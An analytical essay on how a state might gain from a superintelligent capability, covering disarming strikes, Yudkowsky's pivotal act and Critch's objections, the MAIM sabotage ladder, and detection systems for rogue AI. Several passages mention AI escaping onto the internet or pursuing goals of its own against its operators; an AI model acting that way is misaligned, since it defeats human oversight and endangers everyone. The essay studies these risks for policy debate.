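# Would a decisive superintelligent capability be worth most used once, held as a threat, or used continuously?

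## Three ways a decisive capability could pay off

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. There is no public evidence that such a system exists, but strategists already disagree about how a state could gain the most from one. The state might strike once and permanently settle its rivalry with other powers. It might hold the capability in reserve as a threat and let rivals adjust to the danger. Or it might use the system everywhere, every day, and pull ahead as the results accumulate.

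The disagreement usually starts from a comparison with nuclear weapons. In 1946 the American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the main purpose of armed forces had been to win wars, but from then on would be to avert them. Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst, recalls the line in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. On Brodie's view, an arsenal does its job as long as nobody fires it. Commercial AI, by contrast, makes money only if people use it, and Gibbons notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that its business model depends on "rapid, widespread distribution and use".

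That contrast fits the AI products now on sale but may not fit superintelligence. A system able to get through every defence on an enemy's military networks would resemble a weapon more than a software subscription, and its owner might do best to use it once, or never. Strategists use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead that would let its holder dominate all rivals, whether or not it chooses to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner have argued that superintelligence could provide one.

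### Where the gain comes from

A single decisive act is one use of a capability that settles the contest, so the holder doesn't need to use it again. Suppose a state's AI system finds a way to disable a rival's missiles, bombers and submarines in one night. Once the state has done this, the rival can no longer resist, and the state can stop using the capability. Strategists use the terms "disarming strike" and "splendid first strike" for an attack that removes a rival's ability to retaliate.

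A held threat pays off because others change their behaviour when they know the holder could use the capability. A government might show a neighbour that it can switch off the neighbour's air defences, and the neighbour might then drop its plans for an invasion, even though its air defences were never switched off.

Continuous use builds value through routine deployment across an economy and armed forces. A state might run many copies of a system as engineers, supply planners and intelligence analysts for ten years and end up with a larger economy and a better-equipped army than its rivals, without any single dramatic event. General-purpose technologies such as electricity pay off this way: they improve many sectors and yield their benefits as those sectors adapt. Rehman, drawing on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, points out that electricity and the internet took years or decades to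 spread, and that a state's capacity to absorb such a technology has often mattered more than its capacity to invent it.

### What counts as use

Much confusion comes from the word "use". The claim that nuclear weapons are valuable because nobody uses them is true only if "use" means detonation, and even then only after August 1945, when the United States dropped two of them on Japanese cities. Ellsberg writes in his introduction to *Protest and Survive* (1981) that the Americans who ordered and carried out those attacks, and most of the public that learned of them afterwards, thought the results "marvelously successful". Historians still argue over whether the bombs decided anything, but their owners saw the first use of nuclear weapons as close to a single decisive act.

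Daniel Ellsberg, a former American defence analyst, raised another objection to the phrase. He wrote that American presidents had used the bomb repeatedly since Nagasaki, the way someone uses a gun by pointing it at another person's head, "whether or not the trigger is pulled". In a later book, *The Doomsday Machine*, he added that for a certain kind of gun owner, getting one's way without firing is "the best use of the gun". The forum post *A list of nuclear threats* reproduces the passage.

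If Ellsberg is right that a held threat is itself a kind of use, the slogan about non-use is wrong, but the three payoffs can still be distinguished by where the gain comes from. Using the capability once pays off through the damage it does, holding it as a threat through the beliefs of those it might be used against, and using it continuously through the ordinary work it performs. A missile submarine on permanent patrol operates every day of the year, but it is still a held threat because all it produces is an expectation among adversaries. An AI system that spends two years planning one cyberattack runs continuously, but its owner is preparing a single act.

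A threat can also be meant either to stop someone from acting (deterrence) or to make them act or undo what they have done (compellence). Ellsberg's essay includes an example of each from the same region. Harry Truman later said that in 1946 he told the Soviet ambassador that Soviet troops had 48 hours to leave northern Iran or the United States would drop the bomb on the Soviet Union. That would be compellence, if it happened. The analyst Barry Blechman looked into the story and found that Truman had discussed the ultimatum at least seven times, but he also found inconsistencies and no supporting evidence. The example of deterrence is from January 1980, when Jimmy Carter sought to keep Soviet troops out of the Persian Gulf region. He declared that the United States would use "any means necessary" against a further Soviet move into the region, and officials told reporters that this could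 include tactical nuclear weapons.

The same distinction will matter for superintelligence. A state that warns a rival never to begin a superintelligence project is practising deterrence. Demanding that the rival stop a project already under way is compellence, which requires the rival to publicly give up something it already has.

Any of these uses would be harder against a rival with a secure second strike, which is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing any first attack. According to Ellsberg, the Soviet Union acquired this ability in the late 1960s, when it began to put missiles into hardened silos and deploy advanced missile submarines. An attack on such a state would not settle the conflict if even part of its nuclear force survived, and a threat to attack would invite a threat in return. Experts differ on the technical question of whether AI could take away a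 secure second strike. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), thinks it very unlikely.

### Wonder weapons and systemic shifts

The whole dispute appears in brief in a list that Jim Mitre and Joel Predd drew up at RAND, an American research organisation, in February 2025. The list concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. When Mitre presented it to a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), he described AGI as having human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of such tasks, so the list covers superintelligence as well as systems well short of it.

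The list opens with "wonder weapons", capabilities that become available suddenly and give their first owner an overwhelming military edge. Mitre asked the senators to imagine a leading laboratory announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top one percent of human programmers. Such a model might be so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyberdefences that it allowed a "splendid first cyber strike", one that would leave the enemy unable to retaliate in cyberspace. The strike in his example would not disable the enemy's nuclear weapons, so a state with a secure second-strike capability could still retaliate with those.

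The next way is what Mitre calls a systemic shift in the instruments of national power. Many militaries gain access to AGI and adopt it at scale. No sudden weapon appears, but the terms of competition between them change: whether it is easier to hide forces or to find them, whether a few precise weapons beat many cheap ones, and whether command works better from the centre or from below. Mitre bases this on the history of military innovation, particularly work by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, which suggests that being able to adopt a technology has mattered more than achieving the breakthrough first.

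A wonder weapon brings a first-mover advantage, the extra benefit of reaching a capability before rivals do, while a systemic shift favours the state that uses the capability better, even if it arrived late. Mitre does not choose between the two. In a video that accompanies the testimony, he urges the government both to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" and to give operators the technology so that they can experiment with it.

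The second route could also lead to dominance. Mitre went through the list again in a June 2025 talk for Strategic Multilayer Assessment (SMA), an analysis programme connected with the US Defense Department. According to SMA's summary of the talk (2025), the first nation to successfully adopt and deploy AGI could gain a decisive strategic advantage. A wonder weapon, according to the same summary, might take the form of advanced cyber capabilities or tools that accurately predict the outcomes of complex situations, neither of which existed at the time.

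The other three problems on the list are nonexperts who learn from AGI how to build weapons of mass destruction, AGI systems that act as independent agents beyond human control, and instability during the race itself. These are mostly dangers rather than payoffs, but the last is directly relevant to held threats, which the list does not treat separately. Mitre warns that what nations believe about AGI could matter as much as what it can do. A held threat depends on what rivals believe, and those beliefs can also endanger its holder. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that even if an AI-enabled disarming strike is a technical fantasy, a state that fears its rival is about to achieve one may attack first. A proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) tries to make that fear stabilising by having states deter bids for AI dominance with threats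 of sabotage.

### The 2026 dispute over the nuclear analogy

Scholars had been drawing nuclear lessons for AI for years before the comparison itself came under dispute in 2026. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that do so. In a March 2026 *Foreign Policy* article summarised by Libnanews (2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti argued that AI is more like nuclear weapons than electrification because it carries similar systemic risks, needs similar coordination and has shown the same brinkmanship in its early years. Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks in September, thinks the nuclear analogy has already won out over the alternatives and is misdirecting policy. She argues that the United States keeps its nuclear weapons under military guard with safeguards against unauthorised launch, while AI companies try to reach as many users as possible, and the harm comes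 later, when some of them misuse the models. She still accepts that if the models are as dangerous as some experts claim, they should be protected like warheads, though she doubts that anyone can do this. An essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval Politika published in Russian translation, adds that nuclear technology has relatively few applications while AI enters almost every part of the economy, and that no event comparable to those of 1945 has turned fear of AI into political action. In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) distrusts the parallel with the nuclear arms race because everyone knows the arms race ended tolerably well.

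Most of this is an argument about how to govern AI, and it bears less on the payoff question than it seems to. Gibbons describes how companies distribute models in 2026, but a government with a superintelligent means of attack would not have to put it on the market. It could also run its industry on a model while keeping that model's ability to break into foreign networks to itself, so AI could be a general-purpose technology and still yield a wonder weapon.

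### What would decide between them

Much depends on whether using the capability destroys it. Cyberattacks often rely on a flaw that the defender has not noticed, and after the attack the defender looks for the flaw and repairs it. An attacker with only one such flaw can therefore attack only once. Exploding an atomic bomb, by contrast, does not stop the next one from working, and a general-purpose technology tends to become more valuable with use as people reorganise their work around it. A superintelligence might be able to use each flaw it found for only one attack, but it could go on to find others. The case for saving the capability for a single use is strong only if the defender can repair flaws faster than the system can find them, or can learn enough from the first attack to block the rest.

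Another difficulty with a held threat is that the other side must know about it. This was easy with nuclear weapons, because an explosion leaves no doubt that the bomb works. *AGI is not a milestone* points out that, by contrast, people can judge only in retrospect whether an AI system has had transformative effects. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first bomb, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters within days. Even then, Rehman notes, some senior officials in Washington refused to believe the test had happened until they saw further intelligence. He expects no comparable way to detect superintelligence, and Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, allow that the threshold to AGI may be unknowable. The holder would therefore have to prove what it had. Demonstrating a bomb gives the defender little help, but demonstrating a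 cyber capability may show the defender exactly where to look. A state that cannot make its threat believable without ruining it has more reason to strike without warning, or to use the system for ordinary work instead.

The payoff also depends on how soon rivals catch up. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, holds that no technological advantage in military competition lasts very long, because others copy it or come up with something better. Rehman similarly concludes that decisive leads in the contest between hiding nuclear forces and finding them may be brief and hard to recognise while they last. Both reason from earlier technologies, and a superintelligence that speeds up its owner's research might prolong a lead that rivals would once have closed. If they are right, a threat loses its force within a few years, and a state that wants a single decisive act has to act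 soon. Continuous use loses the least value, since a factory that runs on AI keeps its gains after a competitor installs the same system. Analysts at RAND argue that states that lose the initial sprint to advanced AI could still overtake the winners if they manage the disruption better and collect larger net benefits over time.

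## The case for a single decisive act

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the argument for using superintelligence once the "dominance doctrine", and reconstructs it from the statements of researchers, company heads and strategists. Its proponents expect AI systems to take over most or all of the work of improving AI. A project's pace would then depend on the quality of its systems, so the project with the best ones would keep pulling ahead, and rivals could no longer close even a small gap. The leader would turn its systems to military research and develop, for example, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation or defences that stop nuclear missiles. With these it could neutralise its rivals quickly and with little loss to itself. It would shut down every other AI programme, by force or the threat of force, leaving nobody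 able to undo the result.

The decisive act might even come before the leader in AI has a military advantage. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a think-tank paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI), describes a leader that interferes with its adversaries' AI development while still building up its own economic, industrial and "eventually military" advantage. Such an act would only have to reach the rival's computers, not defeat an army.

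The weakest step in the argument for a decisive act is probably the one from better AI to overwhelming power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) examines what an American government project would need to gain control over AI development worldwide. It lists converting a lead in AI into a decisive advantage as one of several difficult challenges, along with keeping the lead and avoiding war, and leaves the question of how to do it to other researchers. Since nobody has a superintelligence to experiment with, the argument can only show what would follow if its premises held, not how likely they are to hold.

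*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an online essay, traces the term "decisive strategic advantage" to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and the underlying idea of an "intelligence explosion" to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. Bostrom also coined the term "singleton" for what the holder of such an advantage might create. In the definition that Amadori and colleagues reproduce, a singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, capable of preventing "any threats to its own existence and supremacy". The definition suggests why a leader might act on its advantage while it still can. Rivals might one day catch up, and a singleton could stop them from threatening it. But the definition doesn't require a strike, because governments could also create a singleton by agreeing to set up a powerful enough world authority.

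### Against a nuclear-armed rival

A state with a secure second strike could answer a decisive act with nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay, therefore argues that a technological edge becomes a decisive advantage only if it overcomes the strongest nuclear deterrent that rivals could build. It adds that past progress was slow enough for rivals to strengthen their forces in time, but that superintelligent military research might outpace them. In a commentary, LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, criticizes discussions of military AGI for mostly leaving out nuclear deterrence, and names Leopold Aschenbrenner as one of the few writers to address it.

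In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagines a billion superintelligent scientists working on military technology, and robot factories that multiply rapidly and produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He expects that within years every military without superintelligence would be "hopelessly outclassed". He thinks the advantage would probably be large enough to destroy an adversary's nuclear deterrent pre-emptively, partly through better sensors and targeting and partly through sheer quantity. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he pictures thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. He thinks none of this requires "godlike advances", though he grants that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down.

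Aschenbrenner's scenario is much less of a single act than it first seems. The strike follows years of research and industrial growth, which are a form of continuous use, and rivals could notice the factories and respond during those years. He also recommends offering a deal rather than striking. Once it is clear that the United States will win, it would promise China and other adversaries non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits if they accept limits on the spread of superintelligence. He thinks they would accept because they would know they could not win. The offer would depend on the United States' ability to disarm them, which it would never have to use.

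In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are more careful about what an AI "superweapon" would achieve, distinguishing two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries but leave nuclear deterrence intact. Their examples include next-generation drones, devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the holder's mercy. It might come from a way to see submarines through the ocean or locate every mobile missile launcher, or from a missile defence good enough to stop any retaliation.

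A single act would have very different results at the two levels. If a leader with subnuclear dominance wrecked a rival's power grid and data centres, the rival would still have its missiles, so it could rebuild and threaten nuclear war against anyone who tried to stop it. One act at this level could do terrible damage without settling the contest. Only a strategic monopoly would let the leader impose terms on a major nuclear power, and most examples of it are capabilities that work only while they are running. An ocean stays transparent only while somebody operates the sensors and processes their data, and a missile shield has to be ready at all times. These capabilities could make a disarming strike possible, but their owner would have to keep them running until the strike and, if any of the rival's forces survived, after it.

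Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation rather than as a new weapon. A state with such a system would have little reason to think one attack would exhaust the system's value.

### Yudkowsky's pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, also supports a single act, but for a different reason. He worries most about an "unaligned" AGI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, which he expects to kill everyone. In *AGI Ruin* he argues that one developer's caution cannot prevent this. He expects that two years after the leading project could destroy the world, five others will be able to do so, and that over time ever weaker groups will manage it with an ever smaller share of the world's computing power. If all the powerful developers held back together, they would only delay the danger, unless progress in both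 hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. Building a safe but weak AI would not help either, because someone else would build a stronger one.

He concludes that while only one or a few groups have AGI, they must use it for a "pivotal act" that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned system. His usual example is "burn all GPUs", the graphics processors on which AI runs. He says he doesn't advocate this, and that it mildly overestimates the power the real act would require. He uses it to test whether the AI in a given proposal could do something that large and still be safe. He thinks an AI too weak to be dangerous could not stop every other project in the world. If people could stop those projects without a dangerous AI, he argues, they could do so today.

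The wiki Arbital's *Pivotal act* page defines a pivotal act as one that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. It illustrates this with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red ones good and black ones bad, and somebody keeps dealing until an ace turns up. A joker that permanently prevents any ace from being drawn counts as pivotal, as does a card that raises the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent, but a card that makes the dealing one percent slower does not.

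This definition covers more than a single decisive act, since a pivotal act can also be the start of a long programme of continuous use. One of the page's examples is an AI that copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. This counts as pivotal, even though it destroys nothing and disarms nobody, because the researchers would then have centuries to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

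### What one act would have to achieve

A single act is enough only if it works the first time, rivals cannot recover from it, and the outcome holds without continued effort.

Success at the first attempt is hard to guarantee because nobody can rehearse on the real target. The notes to Luisa Rodriguez's podcast on nuclear weapons and AI make this point about disarming strikes and malware campaigns. Her guests think AI may increase what an attacker can do, but that near-certainty would remain "brutally hard" to reach. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about his own example, burning all the world's GPUs. An AI can't learn to do this from a thousand failed attempts, because people would notice the early ones.

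A decisive act by AI can also fail because the leader's system turns out to have goals of its own, a risk that an ordinary attack does not carry. Amadori and colleagues identify this as the main disagreement between proponents of the dominance doctrine, who assume that the operators of a superintelligence will be able to control it, and those who expect human extinction. Yudkowsky, who argues hardest that a single act is necessary, doesn't assume such control and is among the most pessimistic about anybody carrying out the act. He holds that the developers of a system strong enough for a pivotal act must get its goals right on the first critical try, and that they are not on course to do so.

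A rival's recovery depends on what the act destroys. An attack on data centres leaves alive the engineers who know how to build the systems. Much of that knowledge is also public, as Yudkowsky stresses when he explains why nobody can simply decide not to build AGI. A rival that loses only its hardware loses time and money. How much time is uncertain, and Barnett and Scher list among their open questions how long a country would need to produce its own AI chips or build a data centre.

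The hardest requirement to meet is that the outcome last without further action, and it can fail at home as well as abroad. Amadori and colleagues note that a state that won the AI race might not be able to maintain its internal stability. If the victory depends on one government staying in power, someone has to keep it there.

### How long a destroyed data centre stays destroyed

A simple case shows when a single attack on hardware would be enough. A leader disables all of a rival's AI chips, and the rival takes N years to rebuild. The rival makes no progress during those years, then resumes where it stopped.

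Suppose that the rival, if left alone, would reach a superintelligence of its own in d years. The leader wants to use its time to finish some permanent safeguard, such as a defence that even a rival superintelligence could not break. Call the amount of work this takes W, measured in years at the rival's normal pace. If the leader works r times as fast as that, it needs W/r years. Without an attack it has d years, and with one attack it has d + N. One attack is therefore enough if

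d + N ≥ W/r.

If the leader still needs more time, it must attack again as soon as the rival has rebuilt, and each repetition adds another N years. In the table, the rival is one year away from superintelligence (d = 1) and the safeguard takes 20 years of work at normal pace (W = 20). These figures are invented, only to show how the answer changes.

| Leader's speed (r) | Years the leader needs | Attacks needed if rebuilding takes 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
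|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 19 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a leader works no faster than its rival, one attack isn't enough, even if the rival needs ten years to rebuild. If rebuilding takes three years, a single attack is both necessary and sufficient only when the leader works at least five but less than twenty times as fast. Below that range, the delay is too short for the leader to finish its safeguard. At twenty times, the leader finishes before the rival catches up, even without attacking. This is awkward for the dominance doctrine, because faster self-improvement makes a short delay more valuable but eventually makes the attack unnecessary. A leader that couldn't tell how close its rival was might still attack as insurance.

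Speed also depends on the kind of work. Arbital's fifty researchers, running at 10,000 times normal speed, would each do about 190 years of thinking during a one-week delay. If the safeguard is mathematics or software, a very short delay would be enough. If it requires mines, factories and sensors on the seabed, r is much smaller, because physical steps such as setting concrete take time however clever the engineer is.

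N will also change. The rival may rebuild in many small hidden sites after the first attack, making them harder for the leader to find for a second one. If better algorithms let ever weaker groups build AGI with ever fewer chips, as Yudkowsky expects, the rival will need less hardware each time and N will shrink. Attacking chip factories and their suppliers would lengthen N. A literal version of "burn all GPUs" would also destroy the leader's own chips, which might return the leader to the top row of the table.

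The case for a single act looks weakest if no permanent safeguard exists, because W is then infinite and no rebuild time is long enough. If N is three years, the leader would have to attack about 33 times in a century, or station inspectors in the rival's country to stop the rebuilding early. Yudkowsky's complaint that voluntary restraint "just delays this time limit" applies equally to one round of destruction. Arbital does list an AI that prevents hostile superintelligences only temporarily as a potential pivotal act, and the table shows that this is reasonable when the delay is long enough for the leader to do something lasting with it.

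### Critch's objections and the replies

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (April 2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch objects to planning for such an act at all. He agrees with Yudkowsky that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe one, some project will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he denies that the first project should therefore use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware. He argues that long before a company has AGI, it will develop other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who did not believe in the danger. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology, so the company doesn't have to do everything itself, by force and at the last minute.

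Critch's other objections concern how the plan would affect the team and its competitors. A team that intends to shut down all its competitors by force has to recruit people who will tolerate an adversarial stance toward the rest of the world. Critch predicts that other institutions will refuse to work with the team and that its members will come to distrust each other. If they get a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can defend themselves. Competitors will learn of the plan, including from staff who change jobs. Fearing for their property and perhaps their safety, they will race harder and take more risks to build such a system first.

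Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI escaped onto the internet, but that the companies building AGI should not be the ones to plan this. His definition of forcible shutdown also includes demonstrating some frightening capability and then demanding a stop "or else", so his objections cover held threats as well as strikes.

Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he offered an alternative. His example is an "AI immune system" that combines a far more secure internet with a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but he would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed a part. He thinks a process is safer because it does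 not change the whole world at once, and more practical because no single group alarms everyone else, though he does not claim that humanity will manage it.

Yudkowsky replied below the post that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer. He asked who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He wrote that he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such things are.

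Other readers doubted that outside help would come. One commenter on the April post wrote that people who talk about pivotal acts picture a world like the present one, in which most organisations are not worried about extinction. The commenter argued that telling these people the job belongs to the United Nations does no good if they can't persuade it to care, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another described a trade-off between a technical lead and political support. A group with an unlimited amount of either could do without the other, but any realistic plan would need some of each.

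The longest defence of keeping single acts as an option came from a commenter under the June post, who was willing to look for gentler acts than melting GPUs and would accept a process if one proved more likely to work. But this commenter feared that extra institutions would hide a plan's flaws and slow down the most careful projects until a careless one overtook them. The commenter argued that rules that make a project less likely to cause harm can still leave the world worse off, citing American restrictions on COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which prevented some harm from bad tests but caused much more through the lack of testing. Another reader answered that the phrase "pivotal act" makes people focus on sudden events and overlook many small changes that could add up. This reader thought the parties disagree about how likely it is that a dangerous trajectory can change gradually.

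Critch wrote about companies, and his objections don't all apply to states. Armies already recruit people who accept an adversarial stance and have long practice in keeping them disciplined. His worry about racing and fear applies at least as strongly to states, since a frightened government can do more than a frightened company. Both sides rely on predictions about how people would behave, and neither cites a case in which anyone tried.

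### Whether enforcement is still one use

If the leader has to police its rivals after the decisive act, it has probably used its capability more than once. One test is to imagine that it switches the capability off the day after the act, and to credit the act only with the gains that survive. In the example of the destroyed chips, rebuilding takes three years and no safeguard follows, so the act provides three years of safety. Any safety after that depends on someone stopping the rebuilding.

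Arbital seems to have had trouble with the same boundary. It lists a unified world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies as a borderline case rather than a potential pivotal act. A strategic monopoly is also on that boundary, or past it. Among the ways a state might make its dominance permanent, Hendrycks and colleagues mention AI-driven surveillance that could sustain an "unshakable totalitarian regime", and such surveillance would have to operate every day.

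Such surveillance would also need constant improvement. Commenters on Critch's June post discussed how to design a system that detects rogue AI. One pointed out that a detector that was never updated would have to work from the start on every future kind of AI, but that updates would give an attacker a way in. Another, an engineer, thought that careful design could limit the damage from a break-in, but that the system might fail to notice a rogue AI. Restricting AI by agreement instead of force would still require ongoing work. Barnett and Scher favour an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI, and their questions about it include which computing power to monitor once it begins and how to prevent anyone from using that computing power in violation of the halt.

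*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* asks how long someone would need to control a superintelligence in order to win. Could a rogue employee do it in a few hours, or the leaders of a military coup in a few days? The win counts as a single decisive act if hours are enough and the result then lasts on its own. If the winner has to keep the system running for decades, the first act only began a long period of continuous use.

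The leader might avoid most of the policing if its rivals believed that it would destroy any new data centre as easily as it destroyed the old ones. They might then never rebuild, and the leader would only have to inspect the occasional suspicious building. But the act would then have served as a demonstration, and the lasting gain would come from the threat to repeat it.

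## The case for holding the capability as a threat

Thomas Schelling (1966), in *Arms and influence*, argued that in a world of nuclear weapons, states threaten to use military power more than they use it. His first chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguishes plain force from the power to hurt. Force works on weeds and floods as well as on armies, because it doesn't depend on what the target wants. Hurting someone gains nothing directly. It helps only if the victim changes its behaviour to avoid more pain, so the victim must expect the violence and be able to escape it by giving way. Pain already inflicted can't be bargained over, so the power to hurt is worth most while its owner holds it in reserve.

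A superintelligent capability could be used as force or as a power to hurt. Destroying a rival's AI chips is force, and it works whether or not the rival agrees. The power to black out the rival's cities could win things that force can't take, such as consent to inspections. The threat also doesn't depend on a capability that works perfectly. A government might give in to the prospect of losing only some of its power stations, whereas a disarming strike has to find every submarine.

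### What the target has to believe

The threat works only if the target knows about the capability, believes the holder would use it, and expects to be spared if it complies. The target must also be unable to disable the capability first.

A rival can't easily tell whether the capability exists, because it is software. Satellites can photograph a data centre as easily as a missile base, but the photograph won't show whether the model inside can break into a military network.

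The target also has to believe that the holder would act. In his next chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling observes that some threats are convincing by themselves while others are bound to look like bluffs. When Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had needed to calculate whether this was the right policy. Declaring war on Germany over Poland was a more deliberate choice. A promise to use a superintelligence against an invader would resemble Churchill's. A threat to wreck a distant country's economy because it is training a large model would be more like going to war over Poland, and the target might doubt it. AI could make such threats more believable by allowing smaller punishments, since shutting down one laboratory for a month is easier to go through with than bombing a city. But a target with a secure second strike could answer even a small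 punishment with a nuclear threat, and Fearon doubts that AI will remove that option.

The hardest part may be convincing a rival that it will be spared if it complies, since without some reassurance it would have little to gain by complying. In the IAPS paper on ASI deterrence, Oscar Delaney considers an American lead over China. He finds it difficult to imagine anything the United States could do before it gained a decisive advantage that would bind it afterwards, because the usual forms of international pressure would no longer work on it. He mentions one possibility, which is to write a rule into the specification for the AI's behaviour that it must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a new AI without the same rule. He suspects that the United States would be reluctant to accept such a strict constraint. China might still expect the United States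 to hold back out of self-interest, since subduing China could divert resources from a booming economy, sacrifice gains from trade and, if some Chinese nuclear weapons survived, put American cities at risk.

Finally, the target might sabotage the capability or protect itself before the holder uses it. Delaney describes computing power as very centralised at present and relatively easy to sabotage, though a government could spread its systems over many sites or move them underground. The target could also plant malicious code in the systems, or merely claim to have done so, leaving the holder unsure whether to trust its own AI in a crisis. Or the target could disconnect its critical networks from the outside world, as governments can already do with nuclear command systems.

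### Threats by the leader and threats against the leader

Strategists who write about superintelligence describe two threats. A state that already has a superintelligence might warn others not to build their own, or states without one might threaten to sabotage whoever comes close to building one.

The leader threatens to use the superintelligence itself to punish. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal, in which adversaries accept limits because they know they can't win, is close to this. In a close race, the countries that matter most would already have their own projects, so the leader would mostly be trying to compel them to change course rather than deter them from starting.

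The sabotage threat relies on malware, saboteurs and missiles that states have now. If it works, no state gains enough of a lead to threaten others with a superintelligence. So it isn't evidence that a superintelligence would be valuable as a held threat, though people often cite it as if it were. It does affect how much a state could gain from superintelligence, however the state planned to use it, because a project that rivals wreck halfway yields nothing.

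### How MAIM is supposed to work

MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025, is the best-known version of the sabotage threat. They argue that a rival's superintelligence would endanger other states' survival if the rival lost control of it, and would leave them at the rival's mercy if it didn't, so those states would disable the project rather than wait. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, the threat of intervention could be enough, without anyone carrying out the sabotage.

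The proposal envisages attacks ranging from covert operations that degrade training runs to physical damage. Delaney arranges the options on a ladder, with China as the attacker:

1. cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
2. sabotage that nobody can trace, for example by hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables
3. frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers
4. conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid
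5. tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
6. nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across the continental United States

He thinks the likelihood falls greatly from the first rung to the last. The ladder matters because a threat to start a nuclear war over a training run would be hard to believe. A state that starts with malware risks much less, and each further step shows the other side how serious the state is while leaving time to negotiate.

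This argument assumes that rivals can see a dangerous project coming. Delaney expects China to follow American progress closely, because American projects probably won't be secure enough to keep Chinese spies out. He also expects the decisive period of AI progress to last months or years. China might miss a
shorter period, while the United States might never gain a decisive advantage if progress were slower. But spies can report what a laboratory has built far more easily than anyone can predict what it will lead to. Influential people in China also seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will scale to superintelligence.

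To meet the need for visibility, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter recommends transparency about AI infrastructure, clear escalation protocols and data centres far from cities. Delaney adds that a government that favoured MAIM might stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals could watch its projects and, if necessary, damage them with malware instead of missiles. A government that preferred to race would harden everything. A state seems unlikely to leave its most valuable project exposed on purpose, particularly as the same openings would let rivals steal the models.

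MAIM also needs some point at which sabotage begins. *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the AI-risk research institute MIRI, tests the proposal against standard conditions for deterrence. The deterring state must communicate a clear red line and credibly commit to punishing anyone who crosses it. MIRI concludes that MAIM in its current form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. The obvious candidate for a red line is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Delaney calls even this "quite fuzzy and continuous". A leader could add a little computing power at a time and never give its rivals an obvious moment to intervene.

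### Why the nuclear comparison is disputed

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side knows that a nuclear attack would bring retaliation. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that this clear red line is part of why MAD works, and that MAIM does not work the same way. Under MAIM, the trigger for an attack would be someone else's research project, which grows gradually and may have harmed no one.

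Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in RAND's Geopolitics of AGI series, goes further and argues that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. In the Cold War both superpowers kept forces that could survive a first strike. Neither could gain by attacking, so both could safely wait. A state that relies on MAIM is threatening a first strike, which its rival may be able to block once it reaches superintelligence. The threatening state would therefore have to act early, on ambiguous evidence, against a rival that knows this and is watching for the same signs. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had warned in an earlier essay of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

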